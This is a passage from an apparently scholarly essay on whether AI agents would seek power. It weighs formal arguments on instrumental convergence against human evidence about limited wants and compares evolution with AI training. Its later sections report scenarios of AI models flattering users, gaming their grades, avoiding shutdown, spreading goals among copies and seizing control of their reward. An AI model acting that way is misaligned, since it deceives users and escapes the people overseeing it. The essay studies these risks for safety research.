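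A person is often both kinds of agent at once, and can know that a habit no longer helps while still feeling drawn to it. Planning might not remove the attraction. If years of success had made being in the hub pleasant in itself, a planner who knew the doors were locked might still plan how to get there, as a miser plans how to get money he will never spend.

### How to count goals

The planner went right three times in four because the example treated every ranking as equally likely. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects this way of counting in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that we learn very little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. He gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the man could easily have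 become one. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit any of them.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the counting argument doesn't show that such rewards are hard to find.

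Thorstad's second criticism uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. Once inside, an agent can move freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the hub example, replacing outcome A with five sheep-counting rooms would give eight outcomes. If every ranking were equally likely, the best outcome would be on the left five times in eight.

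Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to remove, because designers could give every agent a Dreamland. They could instead say that a sensible agent would see that the rooms are all much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he points out that it gives up counting states, which is what made being switched off look unattractive. He is right that a count depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes, and the theorem doesn't determine the right division.

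Dreamland has much less effect on the learner. Adding five rooms on the left changes nothing for it unless the experimenter uses them as targets. Going right still succeeds three times in four, because its value depends on the tasks the learner met, not on all the goals someone could imagine. The argument from learning is therefore more secure than the argument from counting, but it is also more limited, because to predict what a learner will come to value, we have to know what it was rewarded for and how often the same thing helped.

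### Useful, pursued, and pursued too far

Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent may not seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things would help an agent achieve its goals across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

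Thorstad uses money to show the gap between the first claim and the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. He thinks an agent that tried to rule the world would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or have a goal it could advance so far that nothing else mattered in comparison.

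Thorstad argues that the theorem on optimal policies supports the third claim much less than it seems to. An agent that avoids being switched off is dangerous mainly if it already wants something harmful, and the theorem doesn't show that it would. Turner and colleagues also count an agent as gaining power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales could seek power in this sense without threatening anyone.

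Robbing a bank is only one way to get money, so the bank example is less decisive than it looks. Someone who refuses to steal may still work long hours, save and invest. Thorstad's other values rule out certain methods, but they give him no reason to stop wanting money, and he says he very much hopes to be paid every month. So having many values seems to count against the third claim more than the second. It would also count against the second if the available ways of gaining power nearly always conflicted with something else the agent cared about.

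### When positions cannot be ranked by power

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, defends a modest version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He imagines an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. It always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. We know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants, and any pattern of preferences is possible.

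On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely, but not certain, to choose it. If the position widens the agent's choices in every direction, as extra money roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern too, because an agent that stays alive can generally do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died.

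Real choices seldom fit it neatly, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Going right to the hub means giving up A, so a planner who likes A best has a good reason not to go there. If the hub had a fourth door leading to A, no planner would lose anything by going right.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions. In an example with four possible outcomes, the agent in the first position can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. In the second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others.

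Suppose the agent is easy to please and values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. The first position is worth 1 to it, because there the agent can rule out the only bad outcome, and the second is worth 5/6. If the agent is instead hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, the first position is worth only 1/3 and the second is worth 1/2. So we can't rank the positions by power in a way that predicts choices unless we know which kind of agent we are likely to meet.

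The limit matters less if an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both of these agents would want that power unless they had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney concludes that the thesis may predict little about agents in a world like today's human one, where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking power is often risky. It would predict more about an AI agent far more capable than the people and institutions around it.

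The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that very intelligent agents may be biased towards keeping their options open. But disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent with this bias also won't necessarily do everything it can to keep its options open. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, Tarsney reports, but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. He adds that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting.

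Tarsney replies that his results have consequences beyond the definition. For instance, if a position widens an agent's choices in every direction, the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. This is a good answer, but it applies to an agent that weighs its options consistently. A person guided by heuristics may not notice the opportunity.

### Many values and limited foresight

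Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real minds are too limited and too divided to converge on the same means. Natural selection gave organisms many "vicarious selectors", inner mechanisms that reject bad actions before they can do harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These selectors respond to different situations and often conflict, so a person may act on hunger at one moment and on the wish to lose weight at another. Because each selector limits the others, a person rarely takes any one aim to an extreme.

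Heylighen's other argument is that there are too many possible sequences of events for anyone to compute them all. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Heylighen thinks an agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips could not finish either, because it would have to consider rust, termites, blackouts and nesting birds, and then how each remedy might interact with the rest. Living minds avoid this problem by considering only the few steps that seem relevant. Heylighen concludes that instrumental convergence doesn't happen in real agents.

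The argument works against an agent that literally tries to prepare for everything. But an agent doesn't have to list every obstacle to discover that money helps with many of them. People save money partly because they can't foresee whether they will face a flood or a broken roof. Limited foresight can even make general means more attractive, as it did for the learner that moved before seeing its target. Heuristics such as "keep some savings" and "stay on good terms with the neighbours" spare people from searching through endless possibilities.

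Heylighen's point about competing values is more convincing. It gives a reason to expect moderation, and it fits Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank. But competing values don't always produce moderation, because one thing may serve several values. Someone who wants to feed her children, impress her rivals and feel safe has three reasons to want money, and only some ways of earning it will conflict with her other concerns.

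People who expect AI agents to seek power put more weight on planning. Tarsney quotes Joe Carlsmith as saying that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Defenders of the thesis can therefore reply to the appeal to heuristics that a capable planner with a broad understanding of the world would notice when power could help it. To avoid seeking power that would serve its goals, it would have to consistently overlook this while still noticing other useful things. For example, an agent that can work out how to run a company can presumably also work out that controlling more money would make the job easier.

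The reply is strong against the idea that a capable planner wouldn't think of seeking power, but weaker if something stops the agent from considering certain plans. Most people hardly ever consider murder as a way to get ahead, even though they understand what it would achieve. They have been brought up to reject it, but murder would also rarely serve their goals, given the likely punishment and everything else they care about. Training might similarly teach an AI agent to leave some kinds of plan out of its search. That habit would be harder to maintain if the agent's other goals kept making those plans useful, because every new kind of task would give it another chance to find an exception.

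Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objected in 2026 to the assumption that an AI system will have one coherent goal. If he is right, we may learn little about real systems from an argument that begins with a single-minded maximizer. But the formal results don't require a simple or narrow goal. Turner and colleagues allow a different reward for every state, and Tarsney allows any consistent set of preferences, which could combine concern for friends, honesty and whales. Both assume, though, that the agent weighs these concerns in a stable way. If an agent wants one thing in one conversation and something else in the next, neither result applies to it directly.

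The learner at the hub suggests another answer, since it started without a coherent goal. It came to value the hub because the experimenter kept changing its target and the same first move kept helping. An agent with many shifting aims could learn to value money, information or influence in the same way, if these often helped during its training. Amodei's objection therefore counts more against the argument from planning than against the argument from learning. But the learner acquires only a habit of doing what used to work. Without planning, it would have no reason to try a kind of power it had never had.

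## Why do most people stop short of the power they could get?

Most people seem to stop accumulating money and influence long before they run out of ways to get more. They turn down promotions, retire when they can afford to, and never think of standing for office. If people's wants were unlimited, as introductory economics textbooks often teach, they would stop only when they couldn't get any more. Their restraint needs explaining, because power would help with most of their goals.

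### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested the textbook claim that wants are unlimited with 7,860 people. They asked each person to imagine an absolutely ideal life, realistic or not, and then choose one of eight imaginary lotteries. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold each time, up to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time, as Bain explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022). Every lottery had the same odds, so choosing a smaller prize didn't improve anyone's chances. Bain and Bongiorno used lotteries because people might otherwise have thought about the long hours, risks or crimes it could take to get so much money.

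In every country, only a minority chose the top prize, from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that many people chose $1 million or $10 million, few chose $1 billion, and more chose $100 billion. So most people seem to have chosen a sum that would pay for the life they had imagined, while a sizeable minority just took the most on offer. People in that minority tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

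It is odd that so many people would turn down free money, since they could give away whatever they didn't want. But the prizes were imaginary, and Bain and Bongiorno had asked about an ideal life, which may have made people think of houses and holidays rather than elections or research institutes they could fund. Some may have wanted to look modest, and others may have reasonably thought that $100 billion would attract kidnappers and requests for money. The prizes also rose in tenfold steps, so someone whose ideal life would cost $20 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million.

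People might also want more once they had $10 million. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants grow as fast as incomes. He used an American survey, run from 1975 to 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and wanted. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) analysed the full survey of 11,865 people and found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average, and that about a third had none. A list of ten goods can't show that anyone is fully satisfied, because a person who has all ten may want a yacht. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain accepts this limitation but adds that only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so whatever limits people's wants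 can change.

These surveys are decent evidence that most people don't want unlimited wealth. They are weaker evidence of why people stop where they do, because $10 million is far more than most people will ever have, and someone with ordinary savings who goes home at five o'clock still has less than she wants.

### Power over others, or freedom from them

People may also want less power than they seem to, because much of what attracts them to it is independence. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes power as influence over other people from power as freedom from their influence. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people wanted power more when they thought of it as freedom, but not when they thought of it as influence. Gaining freedom also reduced their desire for power, while gaining influence did not.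 *Study Hall* (Savage, 2016) reports that people were three times more likely to accept a job that promised more freedom than a similar job that promised more authority over subordinates.

If people want power for the sake of freedom, they have a reason to stop once nobody can order them about. Having more subordinates would then add little to their freedom, and may reduce it, because they would have to attend more meetings and handle more complaints. *Power and Choice* suggests that power and a wide choice of actions both satisfy a need for personal control, so a person who has enough of one should want less of the other.

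However, participants may have turned down the extra authority because managing people is hard work, rather than because they didn't want power. People also tend to hide ambition because others dislike it, as Choi and Anderson found with status, and a wish for freedom sounds better than a wish to give orders. This line of research also calls for some caution. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated an earlier experiment by Lammers and others on the same two kinds of power, with 295 people instead of 113, and got only part of the original result, though that experiment was about stereotyping and behaviour, not the desire for power.

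Quite a few people pay real money for power over others when researchers offer it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people in six countries. Participants first chose repeatedly between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. The first option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The second gave one stranger 3,000 and the other a smaller amount, which the researchers varied until the participant had no preference between the options. If that amount was 1,400 points, the participant then saw the same two options, with 1,400 as the smaller amount, for a new pair of strangers, and could pay to make the choice or leave it to someone else. Since the participant had no preference between the options, paying couldn't be a way to get a preferred result.

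Of the 1,514 people for whom the method found such a point, 41 per cent paid to keep the choice, 40 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 19 per cent paid to avoid it. Those who wanted the power gave up an average of 8.2 per cent of their allotted money. They also cared less about equality and viewed rule by strong leaders or the army more favourably.

In a laboratory experiment in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), a player could spend up to $2 on the power to change a passive partner's earnings. Both started with $12.30. If each dollar bought the ability to add up to $4, for example, spending 50 cents let the player add any amount up to $2. Players often bought a wider range than they used, and many paid as much for control over worthless points as for control over money.

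So Lammers and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people don't want power in order to be masters over others. Some people clearly enjoy controlling what happens to others, even when it brings them no freedom or profit. But the stakes were tiny, the average person in the six-country experiment would give up only 2.5 per cent of the allotted money for that control, and almost a fifth would pay to avoid the responsibility. For most people, the pleasure of power over others seems too weak to justify years of effort.

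### The price of getting more

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals. He is replying to the objection that humans are intelligent planners and yet often don't seem to seek power. Most people have about the same abilities as those around them, and they face laws, rivals and limited time. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but it makes little sense for most of them to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company.

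Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 people who tried to build a $1 billion company would succeed, and that a successful founder would own a fifth of it. An attempt would then be worth $20,000 on average, for perhaps ten years of work. Most people would earn far more than that in an ordinary job. Collecting the $1 billion cheque takes only a minute's walk. A person can therefore ignore the company and run for the cheque while valuing money the same in both cases.

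Carlsmith is probably right that people would accept a cheque for $1 billion, even though most people in most countries chose far less in the lottery survey, where the larger sum would have cost them nothing. They were choosing the amount they would need for an ideal life, and choosing $10 million for that is different from turning down $1 billion. The survey does suggest that many people would not know what to do with most of the billion.

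His explanation also fits the experiments on buying power better than it first appears to. The experiments deliberately made power useless, so people who wanted it only as a means had no reason to pay for it. On his view, the 41 per cent who did pay need a further explanation, such as a general liking for control that persists even when control achieves nothing.

Circumstances can't fully explain why people stop short, though, because people also pass up gains that would take little risk or effort. Many cashiers, for example, don't steal small amounts that nobody would miss. Carlsmith allows for this by counting ethics among the things that hold people back, but that makes his explanation similar to the one Thorstad favours.

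### Things people won't do for power

Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He admits to bending his scruples now and then, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. He also thinks most people wouldn't want to rule the world if they could, both because they would expect to fail and because they find the prospect unappealing.

This better explains why people avoid theft and violence than why they turn down honest work. A lawyer who turns down a partnership isn't protecting anyone's rights, but other values can limit her ambition by competing for her time. In the 42-country survey by Pick and colleagues, people rated their partners, relatives and children well above status. Someone with these priorities may want more money and still prefer an evening at home. This limit is less secure than a scruple because it depends on power taking time and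 effort to acquire. If the partnership took no extra hours, she would probably accept it.

Byrnes's Approval Reward, the inherited mechanism that makes approval pleasant and disapproval unpleasant, could explain why people have scruples even when no one is watching, since they only have to imagine someone's disapproval. A man who thinks of cheating his business partner may feel ashamed as soon as he pictures the partner finding out, and drop the idea before working out whether it would pay. A planner without this mechanism would cheat whenever the profit outweighed the risk of being caught.

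Byrnes's account is compatible with Thorstad's, because Thorstad describes values that people have and Byrnes describes a process that could give those values their emotional force. But if Byrnes is right, people's restraint depends heavily on whose approval they want. A young man in a street gang may be proud of a robbery, and an officer in a conquering army may expect public honors. The same reward that makes most people ashamed to grab power makes some of them eager to win it when they expect the people they admire to approve.

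### How foragers deal with bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that other people are the main restraint on those who seek power. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he writes that some men in every egalitarian foraging group would like to dominate, but the others join forces against them. They begin with criticism and ridicule, then ignore the man's commands or move away from him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members collectively dominate the strong. The !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they belittled a successful hunter's meat so that he wouldn't become arrogant.

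Boehm's explanation makes the results of Lammers and colleagues matter more widely. If most people care more about not being ruled than about ruling, they have a strong motive to unite against anyone who tries to rule them. Their desire for independence limits how much power they want and also makes power harder for their more ambitious neighbours to get. Carlsmith takes it as given that seeking power has large downsides, and Boehm's explanation helps show why, since some of those downsides come from other people's resistance.

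A simpler explanation of equality among foragers is that they have little worth monopolizing. A would-be chief can't reward followers with meat that rots in a few days, and people who own only what they can carry can easily leave him. The fishing peoples of the Pacific coast of North America were also foragers, but they could dry and store large quantities of salmon, and many of their societies had hereditary nobles and slaves. Ridicule and desertion probably work well only where a leader can't reward people for defending him. Boehm is still right that people actively resist bullies, since nobody would need to mock a proud hunter if pride never led to anything worse.

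### When nobody can stop them

If circumstances and other people are mostly what restrain people, those who escape both should behave worse, whatever their values. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested something close to this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much money to give themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that increased their own pay but reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second experiment, with 240 people, participants who were more honest took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

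This result weakens the hope that values alone will restrain the powerful, but it isn't decisive. The rules of the game allowed the selfish choices, and people may behave differently when they can see their followers. More followers and more options can also increase what a leader stands to gain, so the leaders may have been as scrupulous as before but more tempted. Because the leaders did not have to seek power, the experiment is better evidence about how people use discretion than about how hard they would work to get it.

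Other research suggests that power makes people pursue their existing goals more vigorously. The psychologist Guinote reviewed studies of power-holders and concludes that power makes people both want things more and pursue them harder. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes experiments in which people made to feel powerful needed less information to make a decision, spent longer on an impossible puzzle and were quicker to interrupt someone who disagreed. In some of these experiments, researchers made people feel powerful by asking them to remember a time when they had power, which is a weak substitute for having it. If Guinote's conclusion is right, a modest person with power should pursue modest aims more energetically, and the danger depends on what the person wanted beforehand.

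Rulers provide a test with much larger stakes. The anthropologist Laura Betzig compared about a hundred societies in work that led to *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986). Where some men could harm others without fear of punishment, those men also tended to have the most wives. Few of them seem to have stopped at the level of comfort that the lottery players chose. But most men who seized a throne were already unusually ambitious, so we can't infer much from their conduct about what an average person would do with the same power. Heirs are a better comparison because they got power by birth, and they rarely gave it up voluntarily. The comparison is still imperfect, because heirs grew up expecting to rule, and a king who abdicated might have feared what his successor would do to him.

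*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined presidents who had reached the end of their permitted time in office since 2000. About a third tried to stay on, or about half when the strongest democracies were excluded. All of them had wanted power enough to win their country's highest office, yet most left on time, and they were more likely to leave where courts, parties and voters could have stopped them from staying. This fits Boehm and Carlsmith better than an explanation based only on the leaders' values, although strong democracies may also elect more scrupulous people, so values could account for some of the difference.

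### The ambitious few

The average person's restraint doesn't guarantee a restrained society, because people don't reach powerful positions at random. Suppose that 5 per cent of people want power very strongly and are ten times as likely as others to compete for a local office. They will make up about 34 per cent of the candidates. If the winners are typical of the candidates, and the same difference in likelihood applies when they compete for a national office, the share rises to about 84 per cent. The 5 per cent and the factor of ten are guesses, but even a small minority can end up with most of the top positions in a hierarchy if there are enough rounds of competition and nobody screens them out.

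To some extent, people hold back those who seek power by giving less respect to colleagues who obviously want status. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) points to a similar obstacle for those who distrust everyone else. These obstacles affect people who show their motives, so an ambitious person with good manners may still gain power.

Gidseg's experiment gives some idea of how different people would use power. About 28 per cent of the players only ever raised their partner's earnings, and 37 per cent sometimes raised and sometimes lowered them. Another 10 per cent never raised them when they bought power, but spent as much on it as the 37 per cent did. The remaining 24 per cent bought power at most once. Those who bought it always used it to help their partner, and had the largest effect of any group. Gidseg suggests that these players might make the best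 power-holders, though they are also the least likely to seek power.

An ambitious minority can also change what everyone else has to do. A farmer who wants only to be left alone needs no weapons while his neighbours want the same. If one neighbour starts hiring armed men, the farmer has to find allies, hire men too or accept a master. He now seeks power for defence, although his desire for it hasn't changed. In a small band, the others can gang up on an ambitious man and then go back to their ordinary lives. If he controls an army or a treasury, they need a lasting organization to oppose him, and they then have to restrain whoever leads it.

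## Where does the comparison between evolved people and trained AI agents break down?

Many people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous treat human evolution as a precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of the book's online supplements, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, begins with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and it probably doesn't know that this will give it food later. The few studies on the subject suggest that squirrels lose more than 70 per cent of what they hide. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could plan its stores better. But squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have had a brain capable of such a plan, so selection favoured the urge.

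Yudkowsky and Soares think developers produce AI much as evolution produced people. An AI model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training by gradient descent repeatedly changes each number a little in the direction that would have improved the model's score. This strengthens whatever in the network currently produces good scores, whether or not the developers intended it. For example, developers wanted models that helped people, but people gave good ratings to flattery. Some models ended up with something like an urge to flatter, even when the user was losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI built this way to want strange things and to cause human extinction as a side effect of getting them.

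The comparison supports two predictions. The first is that trained agents won't want what their developers trained them for, just as people don't want fitness. The second is that some of what they want will be broad, like people's desires for money and influence. Evolution and training differ in many ways, and a difference that weakens one prediction may not weaken the other.

### A genome, a lifetime and a network

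In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that training is more like learning within one person's life than like evolution. He explains that selection slightly changes the genes of a species once per generation. Those genes build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, and in most species everything it learned disappears when the animal dies. AI developers instead adjust the network directly and keep the result.

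This changes how we should interpret contraception and junk food. Nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah, although the usual story treats people as if evolution had trained them there and then released them into cities. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, in which similar brains learned from different experiences, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents.

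Pope's argument weakens the prediction of a mismatch. If inborn rewards such as sweetness and approval correspond to the scores in AI training, the human case suggests less mismatch, because people largely come to want what rewarded them. But the prediction of broad desires still stands. If AI training is best compared to a human lifetime, the most relevant human precedent is probably the learned desire for money.

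*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account misleading about evolutionary history and questions its claim that everything animals learn dies with them. The rats that pick up food preferences from one another support this objection. However, it mainly affects Pope's explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly, and the difference between changing a genome and changing a network remains. A reader's reply to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that a lifetime isn't a close match for training either. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. The language models of the time, AI systems that learn to continue text, had no comparable way to keep improving their own weights.

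Pope also sets too strict a standard for using evolution as a precedent. He concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, we shouldn't cite evolution at all. Hardly any historical comparison would meet this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares need little more for their argument than the fact that selection and gradient descent both preserve what works, regardless of why it works.

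They accept that the two processes differ, but think the difference makes AI more dangerous. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, and selection had to build a whole brain from that. Genes that make people truly friendly are a simple way to make them look friendly, while genes containing a complete guide to faking it would need far more space. Gradient descent has much more room. The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. Such a network could store friendly responses for many kinds of conversation without having friendliness as a motive.

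This is a good reason not to infer a friendly motive from friendly behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to power. A general liking for influence is also a compact substitute for thousands of separate rules, and it is less necessary in a network with room for those rules. If direct training makes real friendliness less likely than evolution did, it should also make a love of power for its own sake less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a capable planner would seek power anyway, as a means to other goals, but that argument, known as instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

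### Was fitness ever a target?

Fitness may be better understood as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait than as a target that evolution aimed at and missed. When soot darkened the trees around English industrial towns, dark peppered moths survived better than pale ones. When the air became cleaner, pale moths did better again. Selection favoured fitter moths in both periods, but the colour that made them fitter changed. A process that keeps changing what it favours is unlikely to produce a mind with a single aim. By contrast, a developer who wants a network to recognize cats can reward the same thing throughout training.

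From this point of view, people are a fairly encouraging example, because selection favoured looking after one's children in most times and places, and most parents still care a great deal about their children. An AI that developers had consistently trained to care about people might keep that concern just as firmly.

The objection is right that no single trait corresponds to fitness, but it exaggerates the contrast between evolution and training. Selection favoured each colour of moth for the same reason: birds found it harder to see. Training doesn't always reward the same behaviour either. When a program learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself, a trick earns rewards only until the copies learn to counter it.

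Even a constant score can be consistent with several goals. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants them to say it was helpful may get the same ratings throughout training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this problem by defining a training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards in training, and assuming that the agent learns one of them. It proves that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it has the choice in a new situation. But "likely" depends on which goals in the set training tends to produce, so Thorstad's objection to counting goals seems to apply to this result too. A constant score makes a mismatch less likely than the human case suggests, if the score measures what the developers want.

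### Agents that know how they are graded

Human ancestors couldn't want fitness because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AI models, by contrast, learn from human writing early in their training, so they soon have to understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness". A model may understand a concept without caring about it, but later training can turn these concepts into goals, which selection couldn't do with fitness.

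With the same understanding, a model can also learn how developers grade it and come to want good grades. Redwood Research, an organization that studies how to reduce the risks from untrustworthy AI, calls this fitness-seeking, although "fitness" here means success in training and has nothing to do with genes. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that the best-known type wants a high reward on its current task. Others might want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want developers to choose them for real work.

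*Thou Art Godshatter* describes a creature whose only goal is to spread its genes, which evolution never produced. A model whose only goal is a high grade would resemble that creature. It would do whatever the graders reward and change its behaviour as soon as they changed the rules. People's failure to want fitness is therefore poor evidence that AI won't aim at whatever training selects for.

Writers disagree about how likely such a model is. An earlier essay on the blog Cold Takes argued that anyone who expects a powerful model not to "play the training game" is claiming to know a specific way gradient descent consistently falls short. It reasoned that a model that tries to score well will exploit every mistake the graders make, and so will outscore an honest one. But aiming for a high score gives a model very little help in proving a theorem or repairing a program. It still has to learn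 those skills, and once it has, the extra goal may add little to its score. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, holds that in practice models learn behaviour suited to the situations they met in training, much as dogs adapted to life with people, rather than learning to pursue reward everywhere.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), models that aim at their grades would in several ways be safer than models with a secret long-term plan. Developers can easily give a model a high score, so it may have no reason to fight them for one. Copies of the model don't share a goal, since each wants a reward for its own task, and one copy would report another for cheating if it were rewarded for doing so. Grade-seeking models are also easier to catch, because a model that cares only about the present task can't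 wait years for a safe moment to cheat.

Redwood Research nevertheless describes several ways in which reward-seeking agents could contribute to people losing control of AI. The agents might do work that looks good but isn't, which would be especially harmful in safety research, where mistakes are hard to spot. Someone else could promise them a better reward than the developers offer. If one copy adopted an ambitious goal, it could spread the goal to others through shared notes or memory. Long-term goals might spread the most, because they give agents a reason to recruit others. Finally, a capable enough model might decide that the surest way to get its reward is to take control of whoever provides it.

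In this last case, a modest goal leads to a very large demand for power. Even a person with modest wants, like most people in the lottery survey, might want to own the bank if he trusted nobody to pay him. A model that aims at its grade would probably show little general interest in power while people controlled it well, but would become more dangerous as its abilities grew. People's desires for status and money are fairly stable, so they are a poor guide to such a change.

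### Competition and domestication

People often dismiss the worry that AI agents will seek power on the grounds that human ambition comes from evolutionary competition, which machines never went through. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems have no reason to develop a drive for dominance, because natural selection didn't produce them. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also attributed the human desire to dominate to Darwinian competition rather than to intelligence.

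They are probably right about the drive for rank, since nothing in ordinary AI training resembles competition for mates. But Carlsmith's 2021 argument for taking power-seeking AI seriously depends on power being useful to an agent that plans, and doesn't require an inherited drive. An agent also doesn't need rivals to learn to value money or access. The learner that kept choosing the hub had varied tasks but no competitors.

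Another answer is that natural selection will act on AI after all. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems vary, that some spread more than others, and that new systems inherit features from old ones. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified these three conditions as sufficient for natural selection. Since selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects the most selfish and dominant AI systems to outcompete the others.

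Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary and pass on their traits, and some leave more puppies than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have often killed dogs that attacked humans. Many breeds are therefore meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks's argument would predict. The outcome depends on whether selection is blind or guided by someone with foresight. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development has so far been like domestication. People designed GPT-5, and they could borrow ideas from any other model or make large changes at once. It didn't come from GPT-4 copying itself with small variations and competing against other models.

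Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't make an animal safe. Some breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs, and an army could similarly breed AI systems for lethality. Breeding also produces traits that breeders didn't intend, such as the breathing problems of dogs with flat faces. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond warmly to human faces, but that a superintelligent dog might still replace us with better owners who never tired of playing with it.

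Domestication also depends on control over reproduction, and animals that escape this control go feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Companies already compete to sell AI, but Boudry and Friederich don't regard this as blind selection because customers and developers choose between the systems. Their distinction is a convincing answer to Hendrycks, but it rules out only one route to selfish AI. It leaves open what kind of AI developers produce when they reward success at difficult tasks.

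### Punishing the ambition that shows

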